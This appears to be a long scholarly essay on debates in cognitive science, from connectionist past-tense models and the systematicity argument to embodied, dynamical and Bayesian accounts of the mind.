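The network got over 90% of the sound features right on the 86 new verbs. It even produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", alongside "weeped" and "clinged". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child can learn the past tense without working out any rules or discovering that rules exist. Rules might describe the behaviour well enough, as a geometrical rule describes a honeycomb, without being written down in the mechanism that produces it.

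### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied at great length in *On Language and Connectionism*. They argued that the model was wrong about nearly everything, though they called it a tour de force and thought its precision "virtually unheard of" in the study of how children learn language.

Some of their objections concern the way the network encodes sounds. The Australian language Oykangand has a word *albal*, "straight", and another, *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". The network breaks words into groups of three sounds, and these two words yield the same set, so it cannot tell them apart. The encoding also makes some impossible languages easy to learn. No known language forms a tense by reversing the sounds of a word, so that "pit" becomes "tip", yet the network could learn to do this as easily as it could learn to leave a word unchanged.

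The two sides counted the same test results differently. Of the 86 new verbs, 72 were regular. For 48 of these, the correct past tense was the network's only strong response. For another twelve it was one of several, and for the last twelve the network gave either only wrong answers or no strong answer at all. Rumelhart and McClelland counted 60 verbs on which it produced the right form. Pinker and Prince counted 24 on which it failed, including "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that in a classic experiment, young children gave the regular form for invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments underestimate children, and that children in any case grow into adults, who can always produce a past tense for "soak".

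Another objection is more damaging because it concerns the result that made the model famous. The network began to make errors like "gived" when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to about 80%. Pinker and Prince found no such jump in records of four children's speech, where about half of the verbs were regular both before and after the children started making these errors. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their training exaggerated the change, but they still needed some change of this sort.

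Pinker and Prince also showed that the model's successes were weaker evidence against rules than they looked. They sketched a learner that guesses rules from pairs like "walk" and "walked", strengthens a rule each time it meets another example, and lets the rules compete to produce a past tense. Like the network, this learner would go from "spoke" to "speaked" as the regular rule grew stronger. So gradual learning and competition do not distinguish a network from a system of rules. On their account, the difference is that a rule contains a variable that stands for "any stem", which lets it apply to any verb whatever it sounds like, and the network had nothing that did this.

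The argument went on for decades. McClelland and Patterson later compared both kinds of theory with the evidence on regular verbs. They argued that rules imply sudden learning, unaffected by a verb's sound or meaning, whereas children learn gradually and are influenced by both. The influence of sound and meaning counts against a rule that applies uniformly to every verb. Gradual learning is weaker evidence, since Pinker and Prince had already described rules that gain strength gradually. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after twenty-five years and thought it unclear who had "won", but they found that the model's core ideas had spread into many areas of language research, where people now pay much more attention to the statistics of what learners hear.

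### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn had a more general complaint. They thought that no adjustment to the encoding or the training could turn a connectionist network into a model of the mind, because of the kind of representations it has. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Thinking involves mental representations.
2. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
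3. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain why the one ability comes with the other.
4. The only explanation on offer is that the two thoughts have representations made of the same parts, arranged differently.
5. The representations in a connectionist network do not have parts of this kind.
6. Therefore the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level at which it represents the world.

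Connectionists accepted the first premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the property in the second premise "systematicity", and explained it by comparing a speaker of English with somebody who has memorised a phrase book. The person with the phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Speakers of a language are never like that. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then thoughts must be systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that animals' thoughts are also systematic, because it would be very strange if an animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

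For the fifth premise, they compared two machines that can infer A from "A and B". A classical machine writes the expression "A and B" on a tape, and the expression "A" is part of it. A network has one node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", with a connection that lets the first excite the second. The first node doesn't contain the second, even though its label contains the letter A. The labels are there for the modeller, and the network would run the same way without them. Network architecture therefore allows a network with a node for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John".

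Connectionists could respond by building a network that does have representations with parts and operates on them. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that the network would then merely be the hardware on which a symbol system runs, which they had no objection to. A VAX, a popular computer of the time, is also a network of elements that pass signals and switch at thresholds, yet it processes symbols. *Systematicity redux* summarizes the resulting dilemma: connectionism either fails to explain systematicity, and so is inadequate, or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so is not an alternative to one.

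The fourth premise is open to attack because thoughts can have parts without being systematic. The two sentences about John are both English because "John" and "the girl" belong to the same grammatical class, and either can come before or after the verb. A symbol system could easily have a rule that "John" may only come first. It would have thoughts with parts but could not form the thought that the girl loves John. So a classical theorist, too, has to add an assumption about which rules the mind contains. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected to the fifth premise in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*. They argued that connectionists had made numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks, so the use of structure could not be what divided them from classical theorists.

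### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, tried to avoid both halves of the dilemma. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, described networks as systems that compute with numbers standing for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. A concept like "coffee" would then be a pattern over many units that could differ a little between coffee in a can and coffee in a cup. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought ordinary reasoning would fail if concepts varied this way. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

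Smolensky also proposed a method for storing structured thoughts in such patterns. His own version multiplies lists of numbers together, but a simpler scheme shows the idea. Let John be the pair of numbers (1, 2) and the girl the pair (3, 1). To represent that one person loves another, a network has four units. The first two hold the sum of the two pairs, and the other two hold the lover's pair minus the loved one's:

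| Thought | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| The girl loves John | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

The pair for John appears in neither row, but adding the sum to the difference and halving the result gives the lover, which in the first row is (1, 2), or John. The same scheme works for any two people, so a network that can represent one of these thoughts can represent the other. A process could turn either thought into the other by changing the signs of the last two numbers, without ever extracting the pair for John or the girl.

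In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) described Smolensky's patterns as encodings of classical tree structures and argued that they still did not solve the problem of systematicity. He and Pylyshyn had required in 1988 that the parts of a representation be physically present, because only then could the parts cause what the system does next. In Smolensky's kind of network, the parts can be recovered from the pattern but are not physically present in it.

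That requirement separates the two theories, but it is hard to see why an explanation of systematicity needs it. The sign-changing process responds reliably to who loves whom, for every pair of people. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still object that somebody had to choose this scheme when a less convenient one was possible, but somebody also has to choose the rules of a symbol system.

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this question by training networks to translate commands like "walk twice" into sequences of actions. During training the networks met "jump" only by itself. When asked to "jump twice", they nearly always failed, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected. But in 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on many small invented tasks in which the words kept changing meaning, so that it had to practise combining words it had just learned. It then generalised about as well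 as people did on the same kind of task, and made some of the same mistakes. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found that even ordinary networks learn to combine familiar elements in new ways if they are large enough and their training covers enough of the possible combinations. When the networks succeeded, the researchers could recover the separate elements by taking weighted sums of the units' activity, as in the scheme for John and the girl.

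Large language models are also networks, and they can handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John." It is therefore no longer plausible that a network needs a built-in symbol system to behave systematically. But this does not fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanatory question. They held that systematicity follows from the basic design of the mind, so that a human mind could not lack it. In these networks, it depends on size and training. If human systematicity also depends on learning, then their third premise requires the mind's design to explain something that experience explains.

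### What the connectionists gave up

Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that classical theories had never required explicit rules. A machine can have its program wired in, with no rule stored anywhere, and still process symbols, but a classical machine must have structured expressions to work on. So when the connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland got rid of the stored rule "add *-ed*", they rejected something that many classicists believed in but that classical computationalism did not need.

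The real disagreement was over structured expressions, and connectionists were themselves divided about them. Rumelhart and McClelland did not think that the ability to handle sentences nested within sentences was "of the essence of human computation". Smolensky wanted structure, but in another form. David Touretzky used a network to reproduce features of LISP, a programming language for manipulating symbols. His network was the sort of hardware that Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted.

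Pinker and Prince divided connectionists into three groups. "Implementational" connectionists use networks to explain how the brain carries out symbolic operations. "Eliminative" connectionists expect networks to replace symbolic explanations. A middle group keeps something like symbols but expects networks to change our ideas of what the symbols are and what the mind does with them. Pinker and Prince read Rumelhart and McClelland's claims as eliminative, but they thought the past-tense model itself belonged mostly in the middle group, because they could extract from it an unorthodox theory of how words are built.

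Nearly all connectionists kept the idea of representation. In a passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, Rumelhart and McClelland called their models "strongly committed to the study of representation and process", which is almost word for word the "core commitment" that Gentner attributed to the whole field in 2019. They also kept computation, if that includes arithmetic on the activity of units as well as operations on expressions. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated structured symbols as part of the theory's hard core, in Lakatos's sense, which would make connectionism a new research programme. But the field as a whole had never shared that core. Psychologists who believed in mental images had been doing without sentence-like symbols since the early 1970s, and nobody had thought that this put them outside cognitive science.

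The field's institutions stayed neutral. The journal *Cognitive Science* published Newell's statement of the physical symbol system hypothesis in 1980, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard's paper on connectionist models in 1982, and a special issue on such models in 1985. At the Cognitive Science Society's 1984 conference, Rumelhart presented a paper on how thought emerges from "sub-symbolic" processes, and Pylyshyn presented "Why Computation Requires Symbols". The two sides also read each other closely. Pinker and Prince's best evidence against the past-tense model was Rumelhart and McClelland's own published list of its mistakes.

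The theory-first view predicts otherwise. If a shared classical theory had been holding these people together, they should have stopped dealing with each other when they stopped agreeing about it. We would need counts of authors and citations to tell whether researchers further from the quarrel drifted apart.

### Is the wider theory empty?

On one reading, the computational theory survived by becoming broader. The original claim, at least as many people understood it, was that the mind works by applying rules to symbols. After connectionism, the claim was only that the mind represents and computes in some way. A sceptic could reply that any theory can survive if its supporters weaken it enough. If any lawful change from one set of numbers to another counts as computation, then the weather and the stomach compute too. Nobody could deny a claim that broad, so sharing it would give people no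 reason to work together. Garfield raised this kind of worry about a definition that admitted connectionist computers, saying that the assumption risked being empty.

Smolensky suggested that the only reason a river is not a cognitive system is that it cannot satisfy a wide range of goals under a wide range of conditions. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this depends on how one counts goals, since the river "wants" to get halfway to the sea, then half of the remaining distance, and so on without end. They said the real difference is that people have internal states that represent their goals and help cause their behavior, while a river has none.

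Their answer keeps the broad theory from being empty because it makes representation essential. In this form the theory is false of rivers and stomachs, and both the behaviourists and some admirers of connectionism denied that it is true of minds. One of those admirers was the philosopher Patricia Churchland, whom Fodor and Pylyshyn list both in the connectionist "fan club" and among those who think psychology can do without representations.

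The sceptic has a better case that the broad theory, though it had content, did not hold people together. It did not specify what to build. Rumelhart and McClelland got their predictions from the particular way their network stored sounds and changed its weights. One prediction was that English speakers will occasionally say things like "dripted", which nobody could have derived from the general idea of representation. Kuhn expected a scientific community to have a model solution that its members imitate, but after 1986 cognitive scientists had at least two.

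In this dispute, the broad theory mattered mainly because it helped define a problem that both sides shared. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument begins with a premise about representation, and it would not have troubled anyone who rejected that premise. Connectionists accepted it, so the two sides could argue about what form the mind's representations take and what processes operate on them. That is close to the objective the Sloan report set for the field in 1978.

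The debate over verbs needed even less shared theory. Someone who didn't believe in representations could still have asked why children who once said "went" start saying "goed", and could have tested the network as an explanation against recordings of children's speech. Both sides accepted those recordings as the facts to explain, and they would have had plenty to argue about even with no theory in common.

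## Did embodied and dynamical approaches reject the shared theory?

Nearly all connectionists kept the idea of representation, but around 1990 a looser group of researchers began to question that too. They complained that classical and connectionist models both treated thinking as the step between sensing and acting. LibreTexts credits the philosopher Susan Hurley with naming this picture the "classical sandwich", in which representations are the filling.

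Embodied approaches hold that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. Dynamical approaches model thought as continuous change over time, described by differential equations. Many researchers combine the two, though neither requires the other. If some of these researchers rejected even the broad theory that the mind represents things and computes, they are a better test of what holds cognitive science together than the connectionists were.

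### How much did they reject?

The moderate embodied claim is that the body shapes the mind's representations. On this view, a carpenter's idea of a hammer might include how to grip and swing one, but it would still be a representation. The radical claim is that scientists can explain thinking without representations.

The philosopher Andy Clark holds the moderate claim. He is also known for the "extended mind", the idea that a notebook or a tool can be part of someone's mind, which is less radical than it sounds. When the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation, wrote that "much of the computation was done by the tool", he placed some of the computation outside the navigator's head but still described the work as computation.

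Another philosopher, Anthony Chemero, holds the radical claim. In 2009 he defined radical embodied cognitive science as using "explanatory tools that do not posit mental representations". This definition restricts what scientists may use in explanations, but strictly speaking it leaves open whether people have mental representations.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to a similar view by building robots that reacted directly to what their sensors picked up. He thought it better "to use the world as its own model" than to have a robot build one. LibreTexts quotes him as advocating "no manipulable representations, no symbols, and totally decentralized computation". So Brooks rejected representation, or at least the kind a program can manipulate, but kept computation.

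Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch are harder to classify, although LibreTexts lists their book *The Embodied Mind* (1991) among the radical works. They objected to the idea that the mind recovers features the world has independently of whoever perceives it. They did not object to "representation" in the weak sense in which a map represents a region. In their view, a creature's world and its mind take shape together through a history of bodily activity. Someone could accept most of this and still think that the brain contains states that stand for things.

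### The steam governor

The best-known argument for doing without representations concerns a steam engine. Many machines need a constant speed, but an engine's flywheel speeds up when its load drops or the steam pressure rises. James Watt solved this problem with a device that millers already used. He connected a vertical spindle to the flywheel and hung two arms from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. When the flywheel turns faster, the balls swing outwards and lift the arms. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

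The philosopher Tim van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary one that computes. The imaginary governor would measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change, work out the valve adjustment, make it, and start again. This device would need internal states that stand for speed and pressure. Watt's governor seems to need none, and it doesn't go through steps, because the arms, the valve and the engine all change at the same time. Van Gelder suggested that minds might work more like Watt's governor than a computer.

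Van Gelder gave four answers to the obvious objection that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. First, ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Second, a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. Third, the two are not even properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. He thought the fourth answer was the deepest: angle and speed continuously determine each other, and this relationship is too subtle to be described as representation.

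Bechtel defended the objection in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (*Cognitive Science*, 1998), arguing that one thing represents another if some part of the system uses it as a stand-in. Watt could not make the flywheel's speed work the valve directly, so he added the arms, which turn the speed into an angle that the linkage can use. An explanation of the governor has to include this, whether or not it uses the word "representation". The lag doesn't matter much, because representations can be out of date, as a slow fuel gauge is. A stand-in can also affect the thing it stands for.

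Bechtel is convincing about the lag, but his reply to the deepest argument is less decisive. An engineer who had equations for the angle and the speed could predict everything the governor does, and Chemero has asked what calling the angle a representation of the speed would add. Bechtel answers that it would explain what the arms are for. That helps someone who wants to understand the design, but a definition of representation that covers governors rules out little, which revives the worry that the theory is empty.

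In any case, the governor example doesn't justify rejecting representations in general. A governor responds to an engine that is running now and cannot prepare for tomorrow's load. Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that some tasks, such as long-range planning, are "representation-hungry" because they require a person to take absent things into account. In *Mind as Motion* (1995), van Gelder and Robert Port announced a new worldview to replace the computational "paradigm", but they also wrote that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation". They denied that the rules of the mind apply to representations in the way that the rules of a computer program apply to symbols. In a dynamical model, the rules are equations relating quantities, some of which may happen to stand for things. Bechtel points out that most connectionists could say the same about their networks.

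### Two fingers in numbers

The most successful dynamical model concerns a very simple action, wagging both index fingers. If people start in anti-phase, with one finger bending while the other straightens, and then speed up, at some point their fingers slip into in-phase movement, in which both bend together. If they then slow down, they stay in phase. People who start in phase never switch, whatever the speed.

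Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, explain the equation that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published for this in 1985:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is the relative phase, meaning how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0° when the fingers move in phase and 180° when they move in anti-phase. The left-hand side is the rate at which φ changes, and a and b are positive numbers. The ratio b/a gets smaller as the fingers move faster.

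Suppose a is 1 and a person wagging their fingers in anti-phase slips from 180° to 170°. The sine of 170° is about 0.17, and the sine of twice that angle, 340°, is about −0.34. If b is 0.5, φ changes at a rate of −0.17 + 0.34, or 0.17. This is positive, so φ increases and the fingers return towards 180°. If b is only 0.2, the rate is about −0.04 (−0.17 + 0.14, with both terms rounded), and the fingers drift away from anti-phase until they are in phase.

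| b, when a = 1 | Rate of change at 170° | What happens to a very small slip from 180° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | It halves every 0.7 units of time |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | It halves every 3.5 units of time |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | It doubles every 3.5 units of time |

Very close to 180°, a slip grows at a rate of a − 4b times its own size. If b/a is more than 1/4, this rate is negative and slips shrink. Below 1/4, anti-phase movement is unstable. Near 0° the rate is −a − 4b, which is always negative, so in-phase movement is stable at every speed. *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement* derives the same result from the curvature of the "landscape" on which φ runs downhill. The in-phase valley is always more sharply curved than the anti-phase valley.

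When Kelso and his colleagues proposed this, most researchers thought that the brain stored "motor programs" for skilled movements and ran them as a computer runs software. *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination* calls their alternative "a radical step" for its time. Fuchs and Kelso object that people who have learned to write with a hand can immediately write legibly with a foot, which uses entirely different muscles. They also compare a switch between motor programs to an automatic gearbox, which changes gear when the car reaches a certain speed. The equation makes more specific predictions. As the middle row of the table shows, people close to the switching point should take longer to recover from a nudge. Their fingers should also wobble more before they switch. Someone who believed in motor programs could explain these effects afterwards but would have had no particular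 reason to expect them.

The same equation describes how an arm and a leg move together, and even how two people move when they watch each other. It can be this general because it has no terms for muscles, nerves or anything else that produces the movement. Bechtel thought this kind of explanation was the real novelty in some dynamical research, more than any rejection of representations. Most cognitive scientists explain an ability by finding the parts of the system and what each part does. Some dynamicists instead explain behaviour by deriving it from a law, as physicists do with the temperature of a gas. Bechtel considered the two kinds of explanation compatible, and they seem to be, since someone who accepts the finger equation can still ask what in the nervous system makes it true.

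The equation also did little to weaken Newell and Simon's account, which had left out movement. To challenge the shared theory within its own domain, dynamicists needed an example in which psychologists had attributed concepts to people.

### Reaching for the wrong place

Esther Thelen, a developmental psychologist, found one in infants. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had discovered that babies who have repeatedly found a toy in one place keep reaching there after they watch somebody hide it in another. *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* describes the usual procedure. An experimenter hides a toy under lid A of a box with two lids, waits briefly, and pushes the box within the infant's reach. After six such trials, the experimenter hides the toy under lid B. Infants of about seven to ten months typically reach for A again, while older infants reach for B.

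Piaget thought the younger infants did not yet fully understand that objects continue to exist out of sight. In *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001), Thelen and her colleagues explained the error without appealing to any concept of an object. In their model, a field of activation covers the directions in which an infant could reach. Seeing the toy go under lid B raises the activation at B, but this fades during the delay. Each earlier reach to A has left a longer-lasting trace there. The infant reaches wherever activation is highest.

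A much simplified version shows why the delay matters. Suppose each reach to A leaves one unit of activation there, and seeing the toy hidden at B adds ten units that halve every second. After six reaches, A has 6. An infant allowed to reach immediately goes to B, because 10 is more than 6. If the infant has to wait one second, B has dropped to 5, and the infant goes to A. In the actual model, older infants succeed because activation at B can sustain itself through the delay.

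If this account is right, infants should make the error even without a toy, when an experimenter just waves one lid and then the other. Linda Smith, Thelen and colleagues found that they do. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out that an incomplete concept of hidden objects cannot explain a mistake infants make when nothing is hidden. Experimenters also produced the error in two-year-olds, who understand hidden objects well enough, by making the reaching task harder. When infants sat for the A trials but stood for the B trials, the younger ones searched as twelve-month-olds do. The model can explain this if the trace left by earlier reaches is specific to reaching while seated.

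These results count against Piaget's explanation but are compatible with other explanations that involve representations. An infant who sees someone wave lid B has no object to remember but could still remember a place. The task has become a standard way to measure such memory. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, a review of research with the task, describes success as keeping the toy's location in working memory, updating it, and resisting a movement that has worked before. Thelen's traces of past reaches could also count as representations, at least by Bechtel's definition, since the process that selects a reach uses them as stand-ins for what the infant did earlier. Some researchers who later developed this kind of model write freely about its "representational states". The infant research therefore supports the idea that reaching is part of making the decision as well as carrying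 it out, but this is a much weaker claim than Chemero's.

### Understanding a sentence about a pen

Experiments have raised more problems for the moderate claim. In one popular version, people understand language by simulating what it describes. Someone who hears that Meghan served Michael the volleyball would use the brain's systems for movement and perception to simulate something like the action. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported evidence for this. They asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. People responded faster when their movement matched the direction of the action in the sentence, as when they moved towards themselves for "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 participants, this "action-sentence compatibility effect" was 155 milliseconds, on an average response time of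 about 1.8 seconds.

*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with usable data from 1,278 participants. The researchers, who included Glenberg, published their methods and standards of success before they began, and decided that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to be interesting.

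Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If it made sense, they released the key and pressed another, nearer to the body or farther from it, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The main measure was how soon they lifted the finger. Native English speakers took an average of 1,928 milliseconds when both sentence and movement were towards the body and 1,942 when both were away. When the directions differed, the averages were 1,929 and 1,941. Both pairs have a mean of 1,935 milliseconds. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

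This result undermines one of the best-known pieces of evidence for the moderate claim as it applies to language, but it doesn't refute the claim. Morey and colleagues note that other behavioural experiments use different methods, and that brain imaging shows activity in the motor system when people process language about actions. But that activity could be a by-product of understanding a sentence, which is why an effect on behaviour had seemed so valuable.

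The failed replication does not affect the radical claim, because that claim never predicted the effect. An internal simulation of handing over a pen represents a real or possible action, and Chemero's account does not use representations. The failure therefore weakened the case of the embodied researchers who had stayed closest to the field's shared theory.

### What models learn from text

Large language models, which learn mostly from text and have never handled an object, offer another kind of evidence. Changde Du and colleagues, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), collected 4.7 million judgements in which models picked the odd one out of three objects. From these they worked out which features the models used to tell 1,854 objects apart. Even for a model trained only on text, the features made sense to people and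 grouped the objects much as people do.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how models and people rated about 4,400 words. The ratings agreed most on qualities that don't involve the senses or the body, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. They agreed less on sensory qualities and least on movement, such as how much people experience a thing by using their hands or feet. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people's ratings of visual qualities.

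If a body were necessary for anything resembling human concepts, a model trained on text should have done much worse than Du and colleagues found. But a moderate embodied theorist would expect the pattern Xu and colleagues found, because text seems to convey least about the things people learn by moving. The models in both studies are old, and newer ones learn from many more images, so the gap may have shrunk. The text the models learned from was also written by people with bodies. A model can learn from text that hammers are heavy because people who lifted them wrote about it, so its success can't show that people acquire their concepts in the same way.

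### Do the schools share a method?

The psychologist Michael Dawson describes embodiment in his textbook as "another fault line in a fragmenting cognitive science", but in the last chapter, LibreTexts' *A Cognitive Synthesis*, he argues that the classical, connectionist and embodied schools have more in common than their disputes suggest. He says it is very hard to find any feature that only classical theories have. Computers have long used parallel processing, which people associate with connectionism, and external memory, which they associate with embodiment. Researchers in all three schools also ask what problem a system solves, by what procedure, with what basic operations and in what physical material. Some theories, such as David Marr's account of vision, borrow from all three schools.

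Dawson also thinks the schools share assumptions. He writes that all cognitive scientists treat cognition as information processing, and that each school appeals to representations of some kind, whether symbols, patterns in a network or objects in the outside world. This overstates their agreement. He quotes Brooks and Chemero rejecting representations, and earlier in the book he is unsure whether embodied researchers are redefining information processing or abandoning it. His case for a shared method is stronger, since Chemero could share a method with the other schools without accepting anything he has rejected.

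Dawson wants researchers to build simple systems, see how much they can do, and borrow from another school when they get stuck. In his own example, he and his colleagues built a LEGO robot with two sonar sensors connected to two motors. It had no map or plan, but it steered nimbly around obstacles, and after a small change it followed walls. In a rectangular arena it even confused corners that have the same shape, as disoriented animals often do. But it couldn't use brightness to tell corners apart until they added a light sensor, and it still couldn't learn, so they began to consider adding a connectionist network.

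Dawson notes that Newell and Simon had worked in a similar way. They started a model of human problem solving with the one rule that people seemed to use most, compared its performance with people's, and then added the next rule. Dawson expects that radical embodied researchers who push their models far enough will also reach a limit, probably at language, and will then have to borrow representations. He calls a synthesis "inevitable" if they are open to it. The robot is weak support for this prediction, because a radical researcher could give it the ability to learn and still refuse to describe what it had learned as a representation.

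### Did they leave?

Some opponents of representation had their own institutions before the embodied movement began. Followers of the psychologist James Gibson founded the International Society for Ecological Psychology in 1981 and the journal *Ecological Psychology* in 1989. Chemero's radical programme draws heavily on Gibson. Gibson had opposed the shared theory from the start, so his followers did not leave cognitive science over a theory they had once held.

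Others later set up their own venues. Researchers who build simple robots and simulated animals have had the journal *Adaptive Behavior* since 1992, and philosophers sympathetic to Varela, Thompson and Rosch have had *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* since 2002. Fuchs and Kelso describe coordination dynamics as a field in its own right. So there was some separation, and it seems to have gone furthest among people who saw little need for representations. This is roughly what the theory-first view predicts, although new journals also appear simply because a subject is growing.

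Most of the moderates stayed in the field. The journal *Cognitive Science* published Bechtel's reply to van Gelder and, in 2006, the version of the pen experiment that the 18 laboratories later repeated. The moderates also had some influence on the classical modellers. Modellers who used production rules, as Newell and Simon had, admitted that they had neglected perception and action, and some began to include both in the late 1990s. According to Dawson, these modellers remain very reluctant to let sensing lead to action without a representation in between.

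Thelen doesn't fit the theory-first prediction. She rejected the explanation of infants' errors that many developmental psychologists had learned from Piaget, and she offered a general theory of development to replace such explanations. She was president of the Society for Research in Child Development when she died, according to *Moving Toward a Grand Theory of Development* (Spencer, Clearfield and colleagues, 2006).

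## Did Bayesian models reunite cognitive science?

Bayesian models treat thinking as updating probabilities in light of evidence. Psychologists built many of them after 2000, and some hoped that they would bring the field together. Colombo and Hartmann collect several statements to this effect in *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation*. In 2011 the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and his colleagues offered a "unifying mathematical language" for problems in which people must go beyond their evidence. The same year, the philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and David Danks wrote that researchers had proposed Bayesian models for almost every major phenomenon in cognitive science. After the disputes over symbols, networks and bodies, this looked like a possible new shared theory. Whether it was one depends on what a Bayesian model claims about the mind.

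### Problem, procedure and mechanism

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can study a mind. At the "computational" level, researchers ask what problem the mind faces and what would solve it. At the "algorithmic" level, they ask what procedure the mind uses. At the "hardware" level, they ask how the brain physically carries out that procedure. A child and a pocket calculator adding 3 and 2 solve the same problem. Their procedures differ if the child counts up from 3, and their hardware has almost nothing in common.

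An account at Marr's first level, the computational level, describes a problem and its ideal solution. The level's name is misleading, because such an account doesn't claim that anything in the head computes. Most Bayesian models belong at this level. *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) borrows Marr's comparison with the flight of birds. Aerodynamics explains what a wing has to do to keep a bird in the air, and any arrangement of bones and muscles that does this is consistent with the explanation.

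### The number game

For Bayesians, the main problem the mind faces is induction, or drawing conclusions that the evidence doesn't guarantee. Bayes' rule gives the ideal solution:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the evidence. P(h), the prior probability, is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence. P(d|h), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(d) is the sum of P(d|h) × P(h) over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to one. P(h|d), the posterior probability, is how probable the hypothesis is after the evidence.

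Tenenbaum used a simple game to show what the rule can do. An experimenter thinks of a concept that covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and shows the player a few examples drawn at random from it. The player then judges which other numbers belong. Shown 16, 8, 2 and 64, most people think of powers of two, although all four are also even.

Bayes' rule explains why they are right to. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, so if that is the concept, each of them has a 1 in 6 chance of turning up on any draw. There are fifty even numbers up to 100, so under that hypothesis the chance is 1 in 50. Each example therefore favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8.3 to 1, and four examples favour it by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. The player also has to take the prior probabilities into account. "Even numbers" is the more familiar idea, so suppose a player starts out thinking it ten times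 as probable:

| Numbers seen | Likelihood ratio in favour of "powers of two" | Odds on "powers of two" with this prior |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 to 1 | 482 to 1 |

After one number this player still slightly favours "even numbers", but after four the player is almost certain of "powers of two". The prior also counts against contrived concepts that fit the evidence too well. "Powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so after four numbers its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two". But if it started out a hundred times less probable, "powers of two" is still favoured by about 48 to 1.

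Tenenbaum's players behaved much like this. After a single example, they thought a wide range of numbers fairly likely. After four powers of two, they accepted the others and rejected nearly everything else. Psychologists had usually attributed all-or-nothing judgements to rules and graded ones to similarity. The Bayesian analysis explains when each makes sense. Graded judgements are reasonable while many hypotheses remain open, as they do after one example, and all-or-nothing judgements become reasonable once further examples leave only one hypothesis.

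The calculation assumes that the experimenter drew the examples from the concept. If somebody had picked four numbers blindly and then reported that they all fit, the smaller concept would have no advantage. According to Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, preschoolers and even infants are sensitive to this difference, generalising a new word less widely when the examples come specifically from the things it applies to. Earlier models of learning did not account for how the examples were chosen.

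### Where to start

That paper and *Letting structure emerge*, by McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), formed an exchange in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The two teams did not fully match the older camps. Nick Chater, on the Bayesian side, had defended connectionists against Fodor and Pylyshyn in 1990. James McClelland's team included Linda Smith, who had worked with Esther Thelen on infants' reaching, so connectionists and dynamicists were now arguing on the same side.

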